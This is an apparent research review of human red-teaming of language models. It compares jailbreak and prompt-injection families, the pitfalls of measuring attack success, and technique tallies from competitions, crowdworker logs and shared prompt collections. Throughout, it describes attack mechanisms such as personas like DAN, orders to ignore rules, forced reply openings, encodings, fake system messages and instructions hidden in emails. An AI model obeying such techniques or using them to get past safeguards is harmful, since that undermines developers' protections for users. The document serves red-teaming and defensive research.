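# Coverage Gaps in Human Red-Teaming of Language Models: Five Jailbreak Families and the Reach of Systematic Mutation

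## Red-teaming, jailbreaks and coverage

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately attacking it, to find failures before others do. People or programs red-team a language model by conversing with it and trying to make it do what its developer trained it not to do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of such tests, and that most of them are in English.

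A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training was meant to teach it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who starts with a request P that the model refuses, then submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. The user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. NIST's glossary defines prompt injection more broadly, also counting some instructions typed by the user as "direct" prompt injection. Jailbreaks and prompt injections share many techniques, so research on one is often relevant to the other.

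### Who does the testing

Developers' own staff do some of the red-teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account by one experienced team, still lists as open questions how to extend red-teaming to other languages and cultures and how far to standardize it. Developers also bring in outside red-teamers. OpenAI has done so since launching the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

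Other testers are contractors, or crowdworkers who take on small paid tasks. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 225 people for *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, to attack a model in 8,360 written dialogues averaging about 16 turns. They paid participants for their time so that nobody had a reason to rush. Members of the public take part in organized challenges, which *Reality Check* (2025) treats as a complement to expert testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems. Bug-bounty hunters look for vulnerabilities for a reward from the developer.

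All red-teaming involves choosing which technique to try next. Weidinger and colleagues warn that testers with open-ended instructions may favor weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit. Researchers can check for this skew in records of real campaigns.

### Scoring an attempt

A judge decides whether the response to each attempt counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a model trained to label text), a language model with written instructions, or a search for refusal phrases. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack succeeds.

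The ASR can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated by attempts or by requests. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 requests 50 times, and each request succeeds exactly once. The ASR is 2% by attempts and 100% by requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mismatch in published work. One comparison reported 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack's score used the best of 392 responses per request, while the older attack's used a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

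Repeating an unmodified request many times can therefore appear as effective as a clever jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023, and sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were also poor tests of safety, such as a question about how to use a dating app successfully, which breaks no reasonable policy.

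The choice of judge also distorts the reported attack success rate (ASR). Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight judges over the same outputs from one attack on two older Llama models. The reported ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One human annotator's labels gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

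The judges disagree partly because they look for different things. Wan and colleagues describe a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car, adding that it was false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse. A human reader may well judge the joke harmless.

A judge can even be equally accurate on two models and still misrank them. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

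TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Say that attacks truly succeed half the time on both model A and model B. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on A's answers, the judge reports 60%. With 0.76 and 0.16 on B's answers, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, and the 14-point gap between them is entirely its own doing.

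Human judgment can reveal disagreement, though it does not remove the difficulty. Weidinger and colleagues had two annotators rate every dialogue on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. When the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and added a rating.

### Five families of jailbreak

A jailbreak family is a group of techniques that share a mechanism. As a harmless example, suppose a model is trained never to reveal how a film ends.

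In a roleplay attack, the tester gives the model a character or fictional scene in which telling the ending is part of the role. In a translation attack, the tester asks for the ending in another language, typically one that safety training covered little. Obfuscation disguises the text of the request, for instance by encoding it, swapping characters or splitting a telltale word. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages, perhaps starting with the cast and plot and moving gradually to the last scene. In emotional manipulation, the tester asks openly but adds pressure, such as a claim of grief or urgency.

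The five families describe different aspects of an attack, so they can overlap. Roleplay and emotional manipulation change the model's reasons to comply, while translation and obfuscation change the form of the text. Multi-turn describes how the attack is delivered, and it can be combined with any of the other four. A tester who builds up a persona in Welsh over ten messages is using roleplay, translation and multi-turn delivery at once, and a log that allows only one label per attempt will omit two of them.

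Researchers who want to count techniques need categories that do not overlap in this way. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built an automated attacker for prompt injection around a taxonomy, PIATLAS, that sorts attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text. Its 34 techniques fall into six classes, including separate ones for how a model reads the text, weighs the reasons to comply and judges the situation. PIATLAS groups personas with the situation, so it would separate roleplay from emotional manipulation. The five families are coarser, and are useful mainly because their names match what testers recognize themselves as doing.

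### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues proposed two general explanations, which most later work still starts from.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. Attacks that exploit competing objectives use prompts that make these aims conflict. One technique tells the model to begin its reply agreeably. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 with 32 requests taken from developers' own red-teaming, and it succeeded on 22% of them. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, the success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that much of the effect came from the wording of the opening.

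Mismatched generalization concerns inputs that a model can understand but that its safety training did not cover. A model learns its general abilities from far more text, and more varied text, than developers use to teach it refusals. It may therefore understand an encoded or translated request but answer it without the caution that the plain English version would trigger. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to one such attack. In tests by Wei and colleagues, an attack using a common text encoding succeeded on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and on 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose responses were mostly unusable because it could not read the encoding.

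NIST adopts both explanations, classifying roleplay under competing objectives and encoding and translation under mismatched generalization. It describes multi-turn attacks separately, which makes sense because using multiple turns is a way of delivering an attack. It has no entry for emotional manipulation, which fits best under competing objectives because an appeal to distress makes helping the user conflict with following the rule.

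The evidence for the account is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the commercial models they attacked, so they inferred causes from which prompts worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two proposed causes a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers do not understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks. But the account is useful for planning tests because it predicts that a model trained against one kind of attack may remain open to another kind.

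### Success and coverage

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks succeed, while coverage measures how much of the range of possible attacks a test reached. Technique coverage can mean either the share of techniques in a fixed list that testers tried or the share that succeeded at least once, so a figure means little unless the testers state which definition they used.

Two hypothetical teams each have a list of ten techniques and 100 attempts. Team A uses one technique throughout and succeeds 60 times, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% by attempts. Its coverage is 10%, whether one counts techniques tried or techniques that worked. Team B makes ten attempts with each technique and succeeds 12 times, with six different techniques. Its ASR is 12%, but its coverage is 100% by techniques tried and 60% by techniques that worked. A developer who wants to repair the model learns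 more from Team B, which found six working techniques instead of one.

In real measurements too, a search with a higher attack success rate (ASR) can find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another automated red-teaming system, in which a search that only refined what already worked reached an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored had an ASR of 40.0% and found 81.

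Coverage matters because an attacker can choose which jailbreak family to use. The invented figures below show how often a model resists a determined attacker who uses only one family.

| Family | Attacks resisted |
| --- | --- |
| Roleplay | 97% |
| Translation | 95% |
| Obfuscation | 96% |
| Emotional manipulation | 98% |
| Multi-turn | 40% |

A team that tests only the first four families can truthfully report that the model resists at least 95% of attacks in every family tried, even though multi-turn attacks will succeed 60% of the time.

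Damianakis and Psounis state the general rule. Let C be the set of all classes of attack, S the classes that a team tested, and R_c the rate at which the model survives a best-effort attacker confined to class c. Then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C.

The minimum over the tested classes equals the true minimum if the weakest class is among them, and otherwise it is too high. Adding a class to the test can lower the minimum but never raise it. An average can hide a weak family. With equal numbers of attempts in all five families, the model above would have an overall ASR of 14.8%, even though attacks in one family succeed 60% of the time.

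The rule assumes a best effort within each class, and real teams often fall short of that. Someone who tries two personas and gives up has not measured resistance to roleplay, and the resulting figure also makes the model look safer than it is. A judge that counts refusals as successful attacks can have the opposite effect, so the inequality holds for true rates but only roughly for reported ones. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from prompt injection. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. On the same scenarios, it withstood only 36% when the attacker used a single technique that fakes the structure of a conversation, which shows that the general attacker had not fully exploited that technique.

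Training a model against one family of jailbreaks can leave it vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, refused every request under every roleplay attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because its developer had trained it against harmful roleplay. A test limited to those attacks would have found no failures, yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the full set worked.

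*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the worst behavior testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model can do. NIST likewise cautions that evaluations may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

### Blind spots

A blind spot is a technique or combination of techniques that would work against the target but that the team did not try. An untried technique that would have failed is a gap in coverage but not a blind spot, and testing it would have changed only the team's confidence.

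Whether a gap is a blind spot therefore depends on the model. In tests by Wei and colleagues, one roleplay prompt then in public circulation succeeded on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. A team that skipped roleplay in 2023 would have had a serious blind spot on GPT-4 but would have missed nothing on Claude v1.3, at least with those prompts. A list of what testers left out is not enough to show which gaps are blind spots. Someone has to try the missing technique on the same model and have a judge confirm that it works.

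A red team that tries each technique on its list separately can miss attacks that combine them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques that fail individually can succeed together, because the combination falls outside what safety training prepared the model for. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the list of techniques.

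## What human testers try in campaigns and competitions

To find out which techniques testers choose, researchers label each attempt in a campaign's log by technique and count the labels. Public logs with such labels are scarce. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues named only two that cover multi-turn conversations, one of them Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. They made another from a challenge they ran at Sapienza University of Rome, and presented it in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

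### The Sapienza challenge

The 48 participants were master's students in a seminar course on AI and robotics, and each had one two-hour session. They attacked Minerva-7B-instruct, a small language model from the same university, trained on Italian and English text. The organizers split the students into groups and set nine tasks. Three concerned data: eliciting gender bias, eliciting ethnic bias and getting the model to violate someone's privacy. Three concerned the model itself: getting it to give physically harmful information, other harmful information and made-up facts. The last three concerned the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The organizers had used it to tell the model to observe some arbitrary restrictions, keep a word secret and never disclose the prompt, and the students had to make the model disobey. Safety training does not cover secret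 words, so some of these conversations are closer to direct prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

The students wrote mostly in Italian. They lacked the time and computing resources to run optimization programs, but they could try trigger strings that earlier researchers had found by computer. They produced 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each, and 185 of the conversations succeeded, an ASR of 13.6%.

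Giarrusso and colleagues labeled the conversations by hand, recording every technique they saw, and sorted the techniques into seven families. They kept two more categories, one for trigger strings found by computer and one for plain requests.

| Family | What it covers | Conversations | Successes | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic attacks | Trigger strings that earlier researchers found by computer | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
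| Data poisoning | Gradual escalation, false premises, many examples of a model complying | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Personas, stories, games, research pretexts | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Emotion, authority, urgency, argument, insistence | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracting instructions, very long prompts, requests broken into steps | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
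| Goal conflict | Orders to ignore rules, not to refuse or to open the reply in a set way | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspelling, encoding, split words, rephrasing, rarely trained languages | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | Plain requests | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The rows overlap because a conversation can belong to more than one family. A conversation with a persona and an emotional plea counts once under impersonation and once under persuasion, and if it succeeds, both rows gain a success regardless of which technique worked. The row totals of 2,457 conversations and 330 successes therefore include some conversations more than once. Successful conversations have an average of 1.8 labels, the same as conversations overall, so the students did not succeed more often by combining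 families.

The distribution is still clearly skewed. Impersonation and fiction appear in 51.0% of conversations and goal conflict in 45.7%, while no other family appears in more than 22%. Obfuscation appears in 10.2%, even though that category also includes translation. The table has no separate count for emotional manipulation, which it groups under persuasion, or for gradual escalation over several turns, which it groups under data poisoning.

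The students relied on a narrower set of techniques than these totals suggest. Among techniques used in combination, roleplay was the most frequent (331 occurrences). In 240 of these, the student asked the model to be another AI, such as one with greater privileges or the opposite of its usual behavior. Orders to ignore earlier rules came next (244), then benign framing, such as presenting the request as academic research (240). Benign framing was also the technique students most often used alone, and 36 of the 48 students used it, more than used any other. Choosing it was reasonable, since it was the only technique that appeared in at least one successful attack on each of the nine tasks. Some students used DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a persona prompt already well known in early 2023, which succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations.

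The most effective pair of techniques combined a demand that the reply begin in a set way with a prompt that mixed a legitimate aim and a harmful one. It succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), more than twice the overall rate. Mixing the aims may have added nothing, because the demand for a set opening succeeded 31.1% of the time across all the combinations in which it appeared. With only 20 conversations, a 95% confidence interval for the pair runs from about 15% to 52%.

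Obfuscation's low success rate is only weak evidence that the students were right to avoid it. At the overall rate of 13.6%, its 139 conversations would have produced about 19 successes instead of 13, and a shortfall of six could be chance. The rate also depends on how attacks were classified. The taxonomy lists trigger strings as a kind of obfuscation, but the annotators put attacks that relied mainly on computer-found strings in a separate category. If those 51 conversations were counted as obfuscation, and none already had that label, obfuscation would have 25 successes in 190 conversations, or 13.2%, which is close to the overall rate.

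What testers find also depends on which model they target. A model with seven billion parameters may be unable to read an encoded request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo often was, so its failure to answer one is little evidence of how a more capable model would respond.

The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Attacks on the arbitrary restrictions succeeded 48% of the time, so any technique that students used often on that task looks more effective than it is. The labels also depend on who assigns them. When Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 their taxonomy and asked it to name the techniques in the successful conversations about data and harmful content, it recovered on average 26% of the human annotators' family labels. The exact order of the rows therefore deserves little trust. These problems are much less likely to explain the fivefold gap between how often students used impersonation and how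 often they used obfuscation, though that gap comes from one class, one small model and conversations mostly in one language.

### Crowdworkers and shared prompts, 2022 to 2024

Crowdworkers in 2022 had far fewer published jailbreaks to copy than the Sapienza students, who could draw on years of them. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant, mostly of one to four turns, and tried to make it say harmful things. The assistant ran on one of 12 models, in three sizes and four versions that ranged from a plain language model to one trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The workers did not know which model they were talking to.

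The resulting 38,961 attacks are less varied than one might expect from so many. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of them, an average of more than 600 each. Some workers submitted the same template request for insults repeatedly, changing only the target and the initial letter. Ganguli and colleagues do not count these attacks in their main text, but they note that paying workers per set of five conversations rewarded speed. A tally of techniques in such a log would mostly reflect the habits of a few dozen people.

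There is no public tally of the attacks by method. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by the harm the worker sought, such as hate speech or violence. They often chose the tag "Other", which suggests that the list of 20 topics missed part of what people did. Giarrusso and colleagues write that technique labels for the dataset exist but that outside researchers cannot access them.

The logged attacks have two gaps. Although the models were trained partly on Python code, Ganguli and colleagues saw no attack that asked for harmful code. The second gap is roleplay. When Anthropic researchers attacked the models informally, they found that the version trained on human feedback would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. The released dataset of nearly 39,000 attempts contains no attacks of this kind.

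Within a year, roleplay dominated the jailbreaks that people shared online. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website that claimed to have the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks. Three of the researchers classified the prompts independently, then agreed on ten patterns in three types. Pretending, which includes personas and imaginary research experiments, appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts. Privilege escalation appeared in 14, and attention shifting, which turns the request into a different task such as continuing a text, appeared in five.

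A prompt could belong to more than one type, but the overlap was small. At least 59 of the 78 prompts relied on pretending alone, since the other two types account for only 19 labels, and at least two of those labels belong to the two prompts without pretending. Translation is one of four patterns within attention shifting, so it appeared in at most five prompts. Pretending was the most common type, but when Liu and colleagues tested the prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, those that combined privilege escalation with other techniques were more likely to succeed.

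Larger collections followed. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other places. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common themes were roleplay, privilege escalation and prompt injection, and that success rates on the models of the time reached 95%. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 448 prompts from similar sources into ten patterns, with close agreement between two coders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the patterns involve a persona, an imagined scene, a simulated AI or an innocent pretext. Another pattern is translation, where the prompt demands that the model reply in another language. None of the ten disguises the text of the request, partly because the researchers included only prompts that read as natural language.

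These collections contain the prompts people chose to keep and share. Prompts that failed rarely reach a website, and Yu and colleagues also filtered out prompts that forum users had voted down. They removed duplicates but kept every variant of famous prompts such as DAN, so a persona that many people had edited could count many times. The 97.44% is good evidence of what an imitator would have found in April 2023, but weaker evidence of what people tried on their own.

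A competition log avoids part of this problem because it includes failed attempts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a global contest in which more than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts for prizes. Contestants had to make a model output a particular phrase instead of doing its set task, such as writing a story. This is direct prompt injection, and the phrase could be harmless, so contestants had less need for the personas and pretexts that make a forbidden topic seem acceptable. The paper also lists 29 techniques but has no class for social engineering, so anyone who labels a log with that list will find little emotional manipulation, even if contestants used it often.

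### Attackers who faced live defenses

The strongest evidence that people do not neglect obfuscation comes from a later competition, LLMail-Inject. Participants tried to hijack a simulated email assistant by hiding instructions in messages it would read. The assistant's defenses included classifiers that screened incoming text, a method of marking outside text as data, a detector that checked whether the model had drifted from its user's task, and a second model acting as judge. Participants could adjust their attacks after seeing how these defenses responded. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports 208,095 unique attacks.

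Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared a random sample of 4,000 LLMail-Inject attacks with 4,663 attack templates from thirteen published benchmarks in *SoK*, which sets out their PIATLAS taxonomy in full. A template is the reusable part of an attack, without the specific request. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the records and had to quote the words that justified each label. To check its labels, one of the two researchers labeled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched with an F1 score of 0.97 for the six classes, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because only one person did this check, it cannot show whether other people would agree with that person's labels.

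| PIATLAS class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | LLMail-Inject sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction, for example by canceling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with a fake system message | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a defense can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
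| Scenario framing | The role or situation of the model | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

More than two thirds of the attacks in the LLMail-Inject sample disguised the text in some way, and hardly any used a persona or a fictional scene. The Sapienza students did almost the reverse. Part of the difference is definitional, because PIATLAS counts burying an instruction in noise and splitting it into pieces as obfuscation, while the Sapienza taxonomy classifies similar tricks as cognitive overload. But even if every cognitive overload conversation at Sapienza were reclassified as obfuscation, with no double counting, obfuscation's share would reach only 31%.

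The attackers' goals probably explain more. Attackers use a persona to get a model to discuss something it would normally refuse to discuss. Someone who wants an email assistant to send a message does not need a persona, because sending messages is the assistant's job. They do have to get past software that inspects incoming text, and disguising the text is an obvious way to do that. Damianakis and Psounis likewise attribute the shift to the defenses. But their comparison pools all the scenarios and defense levels in the first phase of the competition, so it cannot show whether attackers used obfuscation more as the defenses got harder.

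The 69% is also a share of attacks, not of participants. LLMail-Inject contains so many near-duplicates that Damianakis and Psounis excluded it from their benchmark totals, which it would have dominated. If a few prolific participants submitted hundreds of variants of one disguised email, as the busiest crowdworkers did with their insults, the share of participants who used obfuscation could be much lower. Heavy use also doesn't mean that obfuscation worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition succeeded.

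One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates and contains almost no obfuscation. Without it, the share of benchmark templates that use obfuscation would rise from 5% to about 9%, still far below 69%. The low figure reflects what benchmark builders chose to include, and their choices leave other gaps. Four benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defenses for AI agents each cover two to four of the six classes, and none contains a template with scenario framing. In prompt injection, then, the curated tests neglect obfuscation, which the human attackers used heavily.

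Real incidents look different again. Damianakis and Psounis labeled thirteen prompt injections that researchers and companies disclosed between 2024 and 2026, including one that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email. All thirteen manipulated the instruction and five used structural spoofing, but only one used obfuscation, or two if a documented variant is counted. Many depended on how the text was delivered, for instance by hiding it in a part of a page that people do not see. Thirteen incidents are too few for a reliable distribution, and they lean toward systems connected to tools.

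### What a low count means

We can learn from a log that one group of people used personas five times as often as obfuscation on one task, but not whether obfuscation would have worked.

If a tester tries a technique ten times and fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate of 5% or higher, the tester would need 59 failures in a row, assuming independent attempts. Few people in a two-hour session will try a failing technique that many times. The log contains no evidence about the success rate of techniques that nobody tried.

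The success rate in the log also depends partly on the testers' skill. People who seldom use a technique have little practice with it and make more mistakes. A tester who encodes a request incorrectly and gets nonsense back has learned little about how the model would handle a correct encoding.

A technique may also have a low count because testers never thought of it, or because they tried it early, saw it fail and moved on. Totals for a whole campaign look the same in both cases. The order of attempts would help distinguish them, because attempts at an abandoned technique should cluster near the start of testers' sessions.

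### Novices and experts

Yu and colleagues asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks and found that they often succeeded regardless of how much they knew about language models. That finding concerns whether people can produce a working jailbreak, and two groups with equal success could still favor quite different techniques. Some of the participants' approaches were absent from the 448 prompts that the researchers had collected online.

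There are signs that testers' choice of technique varies with experience. The Sapienza students mostly used personas, whereas ciphers dominate one set of jailbreaks by experts, and the people who entered LLMail-Inject relied heavily on disguise. But the students and the LLMail-Inject attackers also had different tasks and faced different targets and defenses, any of which could explain the difference in technique.

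Anthropic's 2022 work offers a cleaner comparison of novices and experts, because crowdworkers and the company's own researchers attacked the same models. The researchers found roleplay, which the crowdworkers missed. By the time of the Sapienza challenge, students were using impersonation or fiction in half of their conversations. Novices and experts probably do differ in what they try, but the families they differ on can change over time. Novices took up roleplay once working examples were easy to find online.

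## Why human testers repeat familiar attacks

Researchers have suggested that testers may repeat familiar attacks because they copy published ones, chase quick rewards, or get stuck on a method that worked before. Testers may also share similar backgrounds or lack the time, languages or skill to try anything else. Copying has the most direct evidence, because testers have described doing it. Some repetition is also sensible, since an attack that works is worth using again.

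### Copying what others share

*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) is based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included a penetration tester, professors, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers also asked them to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were thinking. The recordings total 1,603 minutes, just under an hour per person. The study uses grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand.

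*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie and colleagues, 2023 preprint) lists 12 strategies and 35 techniques for attacking language models. The list includes encodings, personas and gradual escalation, and participants also described urgent scenarios in which someone would be hurt unless the model complied. As a group, these practitioners already knew about obfuscation, roleplay, multi-turn attacks and emotional manipulation. The list does not include translation attacks. The nearest example is a participant who used a translation task to distract the model.

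Attacks spread through a small community. One participant estimated that at most a dozen active people on Twitter were behind most of the activity. They picked up each other's ideas in group chats and kept playing with them, which the participant compared to improvised theater. Others published annotated collections of attacks that newcomers could copy and adjust. Professionals copied too. One described a company red team that had used academic methods against other kinds of AI system, but started from scratch with language models and did what Twitter users were doing.

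Most participants kept no organized record of their prompts or the model's replies. They relied on memory and scattered notes, and several thought they should do better. Without a record of failures, a tester cannot easily see which techniques they have neglected. One participant described using intuition to judge quickly which techniques would work, and such judgments favor techniques the tester has used before.

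Participants also had reasons to look for new attacks. Developers blocked attacks from week to week during the study, so a copied prompt could soon stop working. Many participants attacked models for fun and enjoyed surprising answers, and some wanted attention on social media, where novel results do better. Much of what they describe is variation on shared ideas, which can produce hundreds of different prompts within one family.

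Novices also copy existing attacks. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to write jailbreaks and sorted the attempts into three themes. Inie and colleagues note that one theme was prompts resembling existing ones. Confidentiality may encourage this copying, because outsiders looking for examples will find the attacks that people were free to publish. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) write that organizations encourage or require red-teamers to keep the vulnerabilities they find within the organization.

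The interviews are good evidence that testers copy each other, but they cannot show how much of the repetition in a log comes from copying. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counts on purpose, because they wanted to map the activity and include techniques regardless of how many people used them. They also found their participants through public sharing, so they would have missed people who worked alone and never posted. Interviewees can also only describe attacks they thought of. To measure the effect of copying, researchers would have to give some testers a library of published attacks, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups try.

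### Open-ended tasks

Weidinger and colleagues attribute repeated attacks to open-ended instructions. Organizers leave the instructions open to encourage broad exploration, but testers may drift toward the same weaknesses and produce clusters of near-duplicate attacks. Hiring more testers is expensive and may not help, because the new ones can drift the same way.

STAR tried to reduce this repetition by assigning testers different kinds of attack. A program generated each tester's instructions from a template with up to five parameters: the rule to break, how adversarial to be, the kind of use to imitate (such as looking up information), a topic, and sometimes a demographic group for the model to stereotype or insult. Testers chose the topic and had to commit to it before they started, while the program set the other parameters at random.

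To see whether this changed where the attacks fell, Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker attacks, with attacks from a red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker convention, and with conversations that ordinary users had flagged. They sampled up to 4,000 dialogues from each source. Software placed dialogues with similar content close together on a map and divided them into 20 clusters, which reviewers then labeled by topic. The cluster counts for the three red-teaming datasets give these shares:

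| Dataset | Three largest clusters | Share of dialogues in them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medical topics | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Help with malicious acts; creative and sexual writing; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords and account security | 43% |

On this rough count, STAR's attacks were slightly more concentrated than those from Anthropic and DEF CON, though Weidinger and colleagues describe the overall clustering as similar. STAR's largest clusters were on topics its organizers had asked for, while the Anthropic and DEF CON testers, who had more freedom, gathered around topics that nobody had singled out as main targets. So assigning parameters gave the organizers control over what testers attacked but did not widen the range of attacks.

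That control also let Weidinger and colleagues test how race and gender interact, because testers received random combinations of the two. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than its results for race and gender separately would predict, which testing one characteristic at a time would have missed.

The comparison is weaker evidence about jailbreak techniques because the clusters describe topics. Testers could use the same persona for all 20 topics, and the map would still look varied. The datasets also came from different people attacking different models, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the models' writing styles may have affected the map. They did not run an experiment that gave similar testers either open or assigned instructions.

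Organizers could add a technique to the list of parameters. One practitioner interviewed by Inie and colleagues already planned tests in roughly this way, using a grid of identity groups and adversarial approaches to find the combinations where the model was weakest. But each added parameter gives testers more to keep in mind, which is why Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five. They also warn that detailed instructions may make it harder for experts to use their expertise.

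### Pay, time and skill

Weidinger and colleagues also argue that clustering gets worse when organizers reward harms that are easy to identify. This could explain why some Anthropic crowdworkers, who were paid per set of conversations, submitted near-identical requests for insults. STAR paid testers for their time instead, but the two projects also differed in their instructions, models and testers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of pay.

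Organizers could instead pay more for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues cited earlier work on rewarding impactful discoveries but wrote that nobody had applied such rewards to human red-teaming of generative AI. Competitions can also change the task. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes that releases new scenarios every week. This stops contestants from spending the whole contest on one solved problem, although an old technique may still work on the new scenarios.

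Short sessions are a plausible reason that testers repeat familiar attacks, but there is little direct evidence for this. Outside the professional teams, most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. That is enough time to adapt a known prompt, but perhaps too little to learn an unfamiliar technique and get it working. An experiment to test this would have to vary session length and keep everything else the same.

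Some targets take more skill to attack than others. When Gray Swan opened its public contest platform in 2024, most targets were chatbots, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on AI agents, which browse the web and act for their users, now take much more technical expertise, and that fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. This is his impression, and the platform's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members. Fredrikson also thinks that an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of practice. A lack of skill may well keep people from attempting complicated attacks on agents, but it less readily explains why someone chatting with a model tries a persona again instead of a different kind of appeal.

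Organizers often restrict which languages testers use. STAR, like most red-teaming, was only in English. A Welsh speaker in such a project has little reason to try Welsh, so the lack of Welsh in the log doesn't show whether the tester could have written attacks in it.

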